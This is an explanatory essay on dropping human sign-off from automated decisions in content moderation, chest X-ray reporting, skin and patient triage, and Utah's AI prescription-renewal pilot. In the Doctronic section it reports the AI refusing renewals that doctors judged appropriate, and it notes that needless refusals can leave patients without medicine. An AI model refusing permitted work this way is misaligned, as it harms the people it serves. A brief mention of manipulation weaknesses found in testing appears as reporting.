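Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over more enforcement during the next few years. In early tests, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If these results hold up in use, requiring human sign-off on such removals would make enforcement worse, much as human underwriting raised defaults in the car-loan experiment.

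According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company automates a task only if AI consistently does it better than the current process, and it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. Meta also plans to rely less on firms such as Accenture, which it has paid to supply moderators, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported. Meta did not say how many of these contractors would lose their work, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

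People will still make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, and they will handle reports to law enforcement. Someone who loses an account may lose years of messages and photographs, or a business that depends on it, and a false report could send the police to an innocent person's home. TikTok alerts the police to specific, credible and imminent threats to life, but its filing does not specify whether an employee must approve each alert.

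Meta promises that a person will review a user's appeal against a disabled account, but doesn't promise human review of the original decision. An automated system may therefore disable an account without any human involvement unless the user appeals.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals. When a bug causes the errors, staff who spot the pattern and fix the software can help far more users than staff who answer appeals one at a time.

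### The right to complain

Article 20 of the DSA gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions, including removals, reduced visibility and account suspensions. Complaining is free, and users have at least six months to do it. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must reverse a decision if the complaint gives it sufficient reason to.

Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This is review on request, like the right EU borrowers have after an automated credit assessment.

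The wording could allow nominal review. A platform could have software recommend an answer to each complaint and an employee confirm it, as long as a court accepted that the employee had a real part in the decision. Article 20 doesn't set a minimum time per complaint or specify what the employee must look at.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the DSA's first two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. So these systems do more than confirm the original decisions. But the reversal rate doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers missed or how many users with a good case never complained.

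Users appeal more often than American patients, who rarely challenge an insurer's refusal. In late 2023, TikTok received roughly one appeal from an uploader or advertiser for every eight items it removed. Appealing a removed video takes a few taps, whereas a patient who was refused treatment may need letters and medical records.

Appeals seem to work better for people whose posts a platform removed than for people who reported a post. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok received 221,090 appeals from people who had reported content and removed 12,976 items as a result, about 6 for every 100 appeals. It reversed 59 decisions for every 100 appeals from uploaders and advertisers. Many of the reports may have been unfounded, but outside reviewers have often disagreed with platforms' decisions to leave posts up.

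The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta did not give users a way to challenge moderation decisions that complies with the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. It objected partly because users did not appear able to add explanations or evidence to an appeal. Without these, a reviewer would often see the same post the software had already judged and have little reason to decide differently.

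### Suspended accounts

A user who loses an internal appeal can go to an independent body certified under Article 21 of the DSA. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers the large social platforms. In the year to March 2026, when its staff could see the content, they disagreed with the platform in 52% of disputes about removed posts and 63% of disputes about posts left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

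These percentages show that many wrong decisions stand until an outsider reviews them, although, as with appeals against insurers' refusals, they are not error rates for all decisions. The Slovak association digiQ, for example, brought disputes about hate speech, most of it in Slovak, and the centre disagreed with the platforms in 84% of those it could review.

Account suspensions are harder to correct. By March 2026 users had sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which more than 5,000 were within its remit. The centre asks the platform for the last post that led to each suspension. It received that content and could make a decision in fewer than 150 cases, less than 3% of those within its remit. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it could decide on.

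The true share of wrong suspensions could be higher or lower than 35%. Users with weak cases may not bother with an outside appeal, which would make the figure too high. Platforms may find it easier to supply the post when the violation is obvious, which would make it too low. In some cases the platforms told the centre that they couldn't find the content. The centre's chief executive told Courthouse News that platforms often blamed "operational limitations".

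If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. More than 7,000 of its roughly 10,200 decisions of all kinds were defaults. A default decision is procedural and doesn't mean the suspension was wrong. It also may not restore the account, because the centre's decisions aren't binding. Platforms don't consistently tell the centre whether they have carried out its decisions.

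Even a successful outside appeal can mean a long wait for someone who earns a living through the account. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision. An automatic suspension is therefore much less reversible than an automatic removal, even though undoing either takes only a change in a database. If appeals are to be the main safeguard, platforms need to keep the evidence behind each suspension and give it to the reviewer.

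### When an employee has seen the file

Reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States are an exception to the usual pattern, because whether an employee has viewed a file can affect what the police are allowed to do. Federal law requires platforms to report apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police, but it doesn't require an employee to view the file first.

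Platforms find much of this material by comparing hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. If an upload's hash matches that of a known abuse image, software can report it automatically. These matches are very reliable, so a human check would catch few errors.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company's employee has already opened a file, the police can generally open it too without a warrant, because they learn nothing beyond what the private search revealed. Courts disagree about whether a hash match alone also allows the police to open the file without a warrant.

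In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to images that Google employees had classified as child sexual abuse material. Google reported the attachments automatically, and nobody at Google or NCMEC opened them. A police investigator then viewed them without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

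The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that opening the attachments was an unlawful search and vacated Wilson's conviction. Google had reported only a general category for the images, so the investigator learned more by looking at them. The court also held that Google employees' earlier viewing of matching images did not count as a search of Wilson's own files. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had reached the opposite result in earlier cases about hash matches, so the consequences of automatic reporting depend on where the case arises.

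Under the ruling, a platform can still send the report without human sign-off. But in the Ninth Circuit, police will usually need a warrant to open a file that no employee viewed. A hash match should make the warrant fairly easy to get, though applying takes time, which matters if a child is still in danger.

Meta's apps sent more than 2 million reports about shared or re-shared child abuse images and videos in the last quarter of 2025. If each report contained one file and each file took 30 seconds to view, viewing them all would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly 35 people working full time for the quarter. Meta could easily pay for that, but those employees would spend their days looking at child abuse, mostly to confirm matches that the software had got right.

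## Chest X-rays reported as normal without a radiologist

Since 2022, European hospitals have been able to buy software that reports some chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist looking at them. A normal result is good news for the patient, as an approved insurance claim is, but a wrong one can leave a tumour untreated. The software therefore reports only the images it classifies as normal with the highest confidence, and several hospitals that use it still have a doctor sign every report.

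### How ChestLink splits the images

The first product to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist was ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. If the software finds no abnormality with high confidence, it issues the final report. It leaves every other image to a radiologist. Oxipit says radiologists will find that most of those patients are healthy too.

The company gives two reasons for automating only normal reports. Radiologists often disagree about faint marks on a flat grey image, so many abnormal images have no agreed answer for software to reproduce. Radiologists also know the patient's history, while the software has only the image. The second reason also applies to some normal images. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need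 a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. With ChestLink, the doctor who ordered the X-ray would have to recognise that the patient may need the scan.

Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes three stages for introducing ChestLink at a hospital. In the first, the software runs on the hospital's old images to show what share it could clear. In the second, the hospital's radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff check the software's preliminary reports on new images. In the third, the software issues final reports. The second stage is ordinary sign-off, and the hospital uses it to measure the error rate before dropping the requirement.

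Before the EU approved it, ChestLink ran under supervision for more than a year and processed over 500,000 images. Oxipit reported "zero clinically relevant errors" at the supervised sites. This result is encouraging, but it depends on which errors the company considered relevant and on whether radiologists noticed them.

### The Danish test

The best-known test of ChestLink appeared in 2023. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran a commercial tool on X-rays of 1,529 patients, taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* identifies the tool as ChestLink. Three specialist chest radiologists had decided which images were abnormal.

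| | Software cleared it | Software left it to a radiologist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 120 | 309 | 429 |
| Abnormal images | 10 | 1,090 | 1,100 |
| All images | 130 | 1,399 | 1,529 |

The software flagged 99.1% of abnormal images, a measure called *sensitivity*. Radiologists had identified 72.3% in their original reports. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%.

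This comparison makes the software look better than it is, because the software flagged 92% of all the images. A program that flagged every image would have 100% sensitivity but be useless. The study also counted trivial findings as abnormal, and a radiologist writing to a colleague may reasonably leave those out. That probably explains why the gap is much smaller for critical findings.

Because the software was cautious, it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images (28%), as the top row of the table shows. Those 120 were 7.8% of all images. Radiologists would still have had to read the other 309 normal ones. Among outpatients, the software cleared a somewhat higher share of all images, 11.6%, according to *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

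Of the ten abnormal X-rays that the software cleared, nine showed minor findings such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth, from a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, showed very faint signs of pneumonia, which a CT scan soon afterwards showed clearly. The radiologist who first read his X-ray had also reported it as normal, so that radiologist's sign-off would not have caught the software's most serious miss.

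### What a looser threshold buys

A hospital could save more work by lowering the confidence threshold. A second Danish study, with 1,961 patients, tested how much. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the researchers used a commercial tool to score each image for 85 findings, took the highest score as the image's overall score, and tried several cut-offs. They counted images with only minor findings as normal, which gave 730 normal and 1,231 abnormal images. The counts below come from applying the percentages in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* to these totals.

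| Sensitivity | Normal images cleared | Abnormal images missed | Extra images cleared per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 | 15 |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 | 3 |

The first step down nearly doubles the number of images cleared. The second clears only about 40 more and misses another 12 abnormal ones. If a radiologist takes three or four minutes per X-ray, the second step saves little more than ten minutes of work for each additional miss, and few hospitals would want to make that trade.

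At all three settings, the software missed fewer critical abnormalities than the original reports did. But when the researchers lowered its sensitivity to match the radiologists' 87.2%, its mistakes were more serious on average. Louis Plesner, who led both studies, thinks this is because radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's symptoms, so they may miss as many abnormalities as the software but fewer important ones. Software that only matches a radiologist's sensitivity would therefore make care worse.

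### Healthier patients

Sensitivity alone doesn't tell a patient how far to trust a normal report, because that also depends on how many of the people being X-rayed are ill. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal X-rays from abnormal ones. One covered 1.3 million X-rays of migrants at visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, and used a different product, Qure.ai's qXR. Its counts make a striking contrast with the first Danish study:

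| | Danish hospitals | UAE visa screening |
|---|---|---|
| Images that were abnormal | 72% | 1.5% |
| Sensitivity | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Images cleared, including errors | 8.5% | 71.5% |
| Cleared images that were abnormal | 1 in 13 | 1 in 1,250 |

The software in the UAE missed abnormal images about four times as often, but its normal results were far more likely to be right because almost everyone was healthy. It also saved much more work. Routine screening is therefore a better place to drop sign-off than a hospital ward, although an error rate of 1 in 1,250 still affected 749 people.

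The largest trial under live conditions covered 575,549 X-rays from preventive check-ups in Moscow. Software cleared 54.8% of them, and 290 of those it cleared, or about 1 in 1,100, should not have been. The city's costs for reading the images fell by 43.7% over five months.

Some of the Moscow data look odd. The review lists no false alarms among 315,201 normal images. It also lists 45% of the images as abnormal, although it gives the usual share for chest X-rays as 1% to 20%. Counting every flagged image as abnormal would produce numbers like these. Vasilev also led the Moscow study, so the review is not an independent check on it. The 290 misses are more informative than the lack of false alarms, but only if radiologists carefully reread the images the software had cleared.

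### Live use in Europe

The clearest European example is Šeškinės Poliklinika, a public clinic in Lithuania that takes more than 2,700 chest X-rays a month. Oxipit's *Embracing AI for efficient chest x-ray reporting and quality assurance*, a company case study from June 2025, reports that the clinic uses ChestLink for occupational health checks, where most people are well. The software reports about 80% of these X-rays as normal, so the examining doctor can proceed without waiting for a radiologist.

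But the same case study mentions that payment rules still require a radiologist to sign every report. The signature comes too late to count as sign-off if the examining doctor has already acted on the result, and it is only paperwork if the radiologist doesn't look at the image. In its account, Oxipit doesn't report when radiologists sign or how many findings ChestLink missed.

Other hospitals still have a doctor check the result. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays. According to Oxipit, it could have cleared 15–20% of them at 99.9% sensitivity, but Leiden hasn't let it report alone, because a physician must validate each diagnosis. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year. If ChestLink reported that share alone, at three and a half minutes per X-ray, it would save roughly 200 to 270 hours a year, less than a fifth of one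 full-time job. Leiden is studying whether a slightly lower sensitivity would save much more, and whether radiographers or physician assistants could do the first check of cleared images, which would keep human review but make it cheaper.

In Norway, the Vestre Viken hospital trust began a pilot in June 2025 in which ChestLink writes only preliminary reports for radiologists. Its implementation leader called use without a radiologist a "future goal" in Oxipit's announcement (2025). Unilabs, a laboratory and imaging company, also chose Oxipit's products in 2025, starting in Portugal. Oxipit's *Knowledge hub* describes the intended uses as automated triage and second reading.

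More than four years after approval, there is good evidence that ChestLink can clear X-rays, but much less evidence that hospitals let it do so alone. Published counts of missed findings come mainly from tests, not from clinics that have stopped checking its results. The product is still on the market. The Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) completed its purchase of Oxipit in April and plans to develop ChestLink further.

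### Clearing an image or moving it up the queue

Much of the AI that hospitals use on X-rays changes the order in which radiologists read the images or marks suspicious areas for them, but never reports an image as normal on its own. At University Hospitals of Leicester, an English hospital trust, an AI tool called qXR examines 100 to 150 X-rays a day from family doctors' patients and flags the abnormal-looking ones so that those patients can get a CT scan sooner.

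If software that only orders the queue misses a small tumour, the X-ray waits longer but a radiologist still reads it, whereas if software that clears images misses the tumour, nobody reads the X-ray unless the patient comes back with worse symptoms. Mistakes in ordering the queue are therefore easier to reverse, but they can still do harm when the queue is long. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had been waiting more than 30 days for a report, and an ill patient wrongly put at the back of such a queue could lose a month.

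Software described as autonomous can still rely on human sign-off. *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays* (2025) describes software that had processed more than 157,000 images for 17 Indian healthcare systems. It sorted the images into normal and abnormal, but radiologists then accepted or rejected each of its findings.

### What regulators allow

ChestLink's EU approval is a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements and allows its sale in 32 European countries. The mark puts ChestLink in class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices. A second type of scan followed in September 2026, when the company Vara received a CE mark for software that reports normal breast screening exams with no direct review by a radiologist, according to Blake (2026) in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*.

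A CE mark lets a company sell software that works alone, but other rules on who must sign a report still apply. In Lithuania, those are payment rules. For Leiden, Oxipit cites Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and override a high-risk system, but not that they approve each result, so the obstacle is probably Dutch medical law.

The UK is stricter. According to Nash and colleagues, autonomous reporting is currently illegal because the country's medical radiation regulations require a human operator to be the final signatory of a report. They also expect data protection law to entitle patients to opt out of autonomous reporting. The UK recently loosened its rules on automated decisions but kept tighter limits for health data. Nash and colleagues want hospitals, regulators and professional bodies to agree on what level of safety would justify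 changing the radiation rules.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines radiology triage software as software that may alert a doctor to an urgent image but may not remove images from the reading queue, so every image still gets the usual reading. The FDA's recent decisions on chest X-rays also assume that a radiologist is involved. In September 2026 it cleared a program that helps to find lung nodules and other abnormalities (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). In June it gave "breakthrough" status to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts the text of a preliminary report (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). That status speeds up a review but is not an approval.

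### Cervical smears in the 1990s

The FDA has allowed software to clear medical samples without human review before. In a cervical smear test, a technician traditionally searched a slide of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer. In 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine from the American company NeoPath, to do the first reading. AutoPap ranked the slides by how likely they were to be abnormal. A laboratory could file the lowest-ranked slides, up to 25% of the total, as normal without anyone looking at them. Technicians read the rest, and the machine selected some of those for a second reading.

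AutoPap could clear only a fixed maximum share of slides, while ChestLink can clear any X-ray that meets its confidence threshold for being normal. A fixed share wastes effort when nearly everyone is healthy, because people must read three quarters of the slides however clear they are. But it limits the damage from a fault. If a new X-ray machine produced images that ChestLink wrongly rated as clearly normal, the share it cleared could jump from 20% to 60%, and a confidence threshold wouldn't prevent that. A hospital could use both limits and have staff investigate whenever the cleared share rises above its usual level.

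Later automation did not steadily reduce the number of smears that people had to read. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, saves time on every slide but still requires a technician to look at each one. It selects 22 areas for the technician to examine, and if any look suspicious, the technician searches the whole slide.

### Radiologists' objections

At the Radiological Society's 2025 meeting, two radiologists debated whether AI should interpret chest X-rays alone. According to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% of respondents in an informal poll sided with Warren Gefter, who argued that current models were not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. The other 31.6% sided with Saurabh Jha, who thought the task no longer needed a medical degree.

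Software may miss rare diseases because it has few examples to learn from. Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, says AI models that write reports struggle with rare and subtle findings, and estimates that 15–20% of their reports contain unsupported statements. Invented findings are a problem for report-writing products like First Read, but much less so for ChestLink, which only decides whether an image is normal, though it can still miss a rare disease.

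Vasilev and colleagues propose having two independent AI systems read each image and clearing it only if both agree. They estimate that this would cut costs by 40.4%, compared with 43.7% for one system. They also expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors, which is too hopeful because two systems that learned from similar images are likely to miss some of the same rare diseases.

Another objection is that software can get worse when a hospital buys new equipment or its patients change. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), a comparison across datasets from several countries, warns that good results on familiar public images don't show that a system is ready for use. Hospitals normally find such problems by comparing the software's results with radiologists' reports, but the images it cleared would have no such reports. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists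 read a random sample of those images.

Rechecking a sample of cleared X-rays would reveal a breakdown but catch few ordinary misses. Suppose a clinic clears 2,000 X-rays a month, 1 in 1,000 of them wrongly, and radiologists reread one in fifty. They would check 40 images a month and find a mistake about once every two years. If a new machine raised the error rate to 5%, the same sample would contain about two mistakes in the first month. Measuring the ordinary error rate takes a much larger test, such as ChestLink's supervised stage.

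There is no agreement yet on who is liable for errors in these reports. Instructions for radiology software usually make the professional who uses it responsible for the result, which is hard to apply when no professional saw the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, others the hospital. Fergus Gleeson, a professor at Oxford's hospitals, expects the user to bear the blame, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?*. If he is right, hospitals have a reason to keep requiring a radiologist's signature even where radiologists catch very few errors, because it settles who is responsible. Patients may also want a radiologist to sign. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

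Radiologists also worry that their own work would suffer. Without the easy images, they would spend their day on difficult ones, which is tiring and could lead to more mistakes. They might also become less sure of what a healthy chest looks like if they rarely saw one. A radiologist at the Lithuanian clinic said healthy X-rays had "no educational value", but Nash and colleagues consider recognizing a normal image a critical skill that is sometimes harder than spotting disease. They suggest that trainees write second reports on some of the images that AI has cleared. Those reports could also be part of the audit if an experienced radiologist checks them.

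## Sorting patients and renewing prescriptions

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and who should provide it. If triage software sends a sick patient away, the error can be fatal. Sending a well patient to a specialist mostly wastes an appointment, although someone else may have needed it. Decisions about renewing prescriptions can also harm patients, either by keeping them on a medicine that no longer suits them or by letting them run out of one that does.

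### Skin lesions

In England, a family doctor (GP) who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway, and most of those patients turn out not to have it. DERM, software made by the British company Skin Analytics, sorts these patients. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a phone, and DERM classifies it as a type of cancer, a precancerous growth or something harmless. Dermatologists review the suspicious lesions. Where a hospital lets DERM act alone, a patient with a harmless result can go home without a dermatologist seeing the picture. A person assesses lesions that are hard to photograph, such as those under a nail or hidden by hair.

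In 2025 NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices, supported using DERM while the NHS gathers more evidence. It judged DERM about as accurate as dermatologists working from photographs, and estimated that the software could roughly halve the number of urgent cases dermatologists see. Evidence on black and brown skin was limited.

An example with invented numbers shows what halving dermatologists' work could involve. Suppose GPs refer 1,000 people, of whom 60 have cancer. The software flags 57 of the 60 and clears 500 of the 940 healthy people. Dermatologists now see 497 patients instead of 1,000, and may see the 57 with cancer sooner. But three of the 503 people sent home have cancer, about 1 in 168. Dermatologists would have missed some cancers too, so the fair comparison is with the number they would have missed.

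Human review on request offers little protection here, because a patient who is told that a mole is harmless has no reason to ask for it. If the mole is a melanoma, it may have spread by the time it visibly changes.

### GP appointments

Rapid Health's Smart Triage automates a less final decision, which is how soon a GP practice's patients need to be seen and by whom. Patients describe their problem in an online form, and the software asks further questions, makes the decision, and offers suitable appointments. It directs patients with apparent emergencies to emergency services, and staff can help people who can't use the form.

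An evaluation at the Groves Medical Centre, an English practice, found that the software allocated 91% of appointments without staff. The wait for a bookable appointment fell from 11 days to three. These figures measure speed, but a safety test would also have to count patients who got an appointment too late.

Most patients still see a clinician, who can correct a wrong priority at the appointment. The software can therefore make more mistakes than DERM before it does the same harm, as long as it recognizes the few patients who can't wait, such as a man with chest pain who may die before his appointment.

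### Emergency departments

In emergency departments, software usually suggests an urgency level, and a nurse or doctor confirms it. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (needs little more than an examination).

Nurses make many triage errors without software. Dana Sax and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California and found that nurses had rated 3.3% of patients as less urgent than they were and 28.9% as more urgent. This suggests that nurses strongly favour the safer error, though rating too many patients as urgent also makes it harder to find the sickest.

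The cost rule favours keeping sign-off here even if the software is better on average. A nurse is already with the patient, so confirming a suggestion takes seconds. The nurse may also see that the patient is grey, sweating or confused, and the software may not have that information.

It is harder to tell who is right when a nurse overrides the software. A hospital can check whether the patient later needed intensive care, but patients rated more urgent get treated sooner, and that early treatment may be why a patient never needed intensive care.

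Liability may also discourage overrides. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient suing the radiologist, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. That share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A nurse who downgrades a patient the software rated urgent takes a similar legal risk, while one who accepts an unnecessarily high rating probably takes very little. Sign-off could therefore do more to correct ratings that are too low than ratings that are too high.

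### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began letting residents use an AI service called Doctronic to renew some of their prescriptions. Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe, so the state granted the company a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, which temporarily waives certain rules for a supervised test.

A patient pays $4, confirms their identity and answers questions about their health. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). It can send a renewal to a pharmacy or pass the patient to a doctor. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a reporter who was transferred to a doctor by video after the software refused their request. The reporter then declined the medicine because they had refilled it recently.

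The service covers about 190 medicines for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a medicine or change a treatment plan. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

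The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory results before a renewal for patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a recent blood test for those on the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposes screening questions about bleeding, and sending patients who answer yes to any of them to a doctor. The list has become safer since the launch. Utah's AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and by July several medicines had come off the list, including one for that condition.

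### Removing sign-off in stages

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the number of requests at each stage, counted separately for each group of medicines:

| Requests in each group | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|
| First 250 | Every request, before the prescription goes out |
| Next 1,000 | Requests after the prescription has gone out |
| All later requests | Cases the software escalates, plus random samples |

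Accounts differ on how many cases the company will check in the middle stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 10%, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* also describes a sample of about 10% after the first 250. Checking all 1,000 cases would reveal far more errors than checking 100.

Counting by group prevents the software from gaining independence on risky medicines through its record on easy ones, but it also slows progress. Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, so at most nine groups could have reached 250. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals, and if only those count, at most two groups could have. Fierce Healthcare reported that seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the AI's decisions. The agreement lasts 12 months from 6 January,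 so it will soon expire unless the state extends or replaces it.

In Utah's second renewal pilot, which a company called Legion runs for psychiatric medicines, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Legion could pass the first stage with up to four disagreements and the second with up to nine. Whether it should pass depends on what the disagreements are about, since missing a sign of mania is much worse than disputing a missing date. Passing the first stage would also be weak evidence about rare dangers. If 1 renewal in 500 were dangerous, a set of 250 would contain no dangerous renewals about 61% of the time.

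### What the first results measure

Doctronic published results for its first five months. The counts below apply the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reports to 1,000 requests:

| AI's recommendation | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
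| Don't renew | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Don't renew | Doctor thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

Doctronic says that doctors agreed with its renewals 97% of the time, counting the first two rows as agreement. But a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so nobody rechecked the first doctor's approvals, and the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The first doctors alone agreed 91% of the time, though many of their doubts may have been unnecessary, since the second doctor usually agreed with the AI.

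The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. Suppose a patient's kidneys have begun to fail and she doesn't know. The AI renews her medicine, the doctor sees the same answers and agrees, and the case counts as a success. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, say, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The American College of Physicians (ACP) likewise argues that agreement rates alone don't show the tool is safe to use without a doctor's approval.

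Utah's AI office considered requiring access to patients' full medical records, which would help with this problem. It recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share them or have a free video appointment, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office also questioned how useful ordinary sign-off is. It noted that in many clinics a covering doctor approves refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization. That is a good argument against comparing Doctronic with an ideal doctor, but a weaker defence of the whole scheme because, as the office acknowledges, up-to-date records matter most for long-term illness.

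There is still little independent evidence. About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, though an outside test had found potential weaknesses if users tried to manipulate the system. Ten volunteer clinicians have since begun reviewing the company's figures for the state. Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If these were among the fewer than 600 completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of them.

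Doctronic's other error is excessive caution, and the company says it can "tune the system" to approve more. Utah's AI office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed, so needless refusals can harm patients. But tuning changes the software that the doctors tested. A hundred reviews of a cautious version provide little evidence about the borderline cases that only a less cautious version would approve.

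The state's medical board wanted the pilot stopped. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That reason will no longer apply once the pilot reaches its second stage.

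### Who is liable

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. Patients keep every legal remedy against the company, which must cover claims against the state offices involved and also carries malpractice insurance.

However, when Utah's AI office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months for the cap to exceed $200. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The *JAMA Internal Medicine*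 article, published at the end of August, still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration.

Utah's AI office published a draft law on 24 November that would settle more of the question of who is liable. Under the draft, no agreement with the state could waive malpractice liability. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its decision, anyone who controls the system could be sued as a health care provider, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them. If a clinician reviews the decision first, the law would presume that the clinician met the standard of care unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

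The draft also defines meaningful review more strictly than most of the laws on insurers do. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the power to change or reject it. The definition excludes checking only samples, letting a decision go ahead unless the clinician stops it, and review by someone with too many cases, too little time or too little information. A doctor clearing a long refill queue might not meet that definition, even though doctors have renewed prescriptions that way for years.

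### State limits on clinical decisions by AI

Other states protect the professions more directly. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* describes a 2025 Oregon law that bars chatbots from using the title "nurse". A Delaware law of April 2026 bars any nonhuman entity from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, according to Silverboard and colleagues. Even so, Delaware is setting up a programme for testing AI under relaxed rules.

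Maine goes further in mental health care. Since April 2026, its law has allowed licensed professionals to use AI for administrative and limited supplementary tasks, but not for treatment decisions, therapeutic communication or independent contact with patients. An AI's treatment decision would be unlawful there even if a therapist signed off on it. Idaho, Nebraska and Tennessee have passed narrower laws against presenting chatbots as qualified to provide mental health care.

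By contrast, bills in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere would formally license AI medical services, Perrone reports. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft that members of the conservative legislators' group submitted for debate, would recognize autonomous AI as a type of health care provider. The FDA has not authorized any AI chatbot and has indicated that it mostly won't intervene. Doctronic's executives, who consider the service part of state-regulated medical practice, wouldn't say whether they had asked the agency for permission.

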